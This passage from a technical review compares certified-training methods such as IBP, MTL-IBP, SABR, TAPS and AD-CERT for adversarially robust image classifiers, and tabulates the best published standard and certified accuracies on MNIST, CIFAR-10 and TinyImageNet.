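Gowal and colleagues used such a mixture in 2018. Later work dropped it, but the search selected it again. Kaulen and colleagues define the final $\kappa$ as a fraction of its starting value. If their tables list that fraction, the three IBP configurations they give for 8/255 end with $\kappa$ between 0.46 and 0.72, which puts about half or more of the weight on the ordinary loss.

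So the IBP that competes with SABR at 8/255 also has weaker regularisation, although it trains on the full box and uses no attack. This narrows the gap in standard accuracy between IBP and MTL-IBP. In CTBENCH, MTL-IBP was 5.8 points higher at nearly the same certified accuracy. In the 2026 evaluation, the gap was 1.6 points between an IBP configuration that certified 35.09% and an MTL-IBP configuration that certified 35.27%.

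The two evaluations are therefore compatible. At 8/255, weaker regularisation can recover several points of standard accuracy, but this doesn't require small boxes, and none of the methods clearly improved certified accuracy as well.

### The best published results

The highest certified accuracies among the works discussed so far come from five different methods:

| Setting | Method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
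|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | TAPS | 99.16% | 98.52% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 98.52% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, IBP-based methods only | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.75% | 30.67% |

The TAPS result is from CTBENCH, and those for IBP and MTL-IBP are from Kaulen and colleagues. AD-CERT, the distillation method from 2026, certifies 0.6 points more than the best MTL-IBP network at 2/255 and less than 0.1 points more at 8/255. Only the first difference exceeds the half-point threshold that Kaulen and colleagues use, and the two methods did not receive the same tuning in either comparison.

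SABR holds none of these records, but it remains competitive when standard accuracy also matters. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one SABR configuration reaches 82.0% standard and 64.1% certified accuracy. This is close to the 81.6% and 64.6% published for CC-Dist, which additionally requires a robust teacher network.
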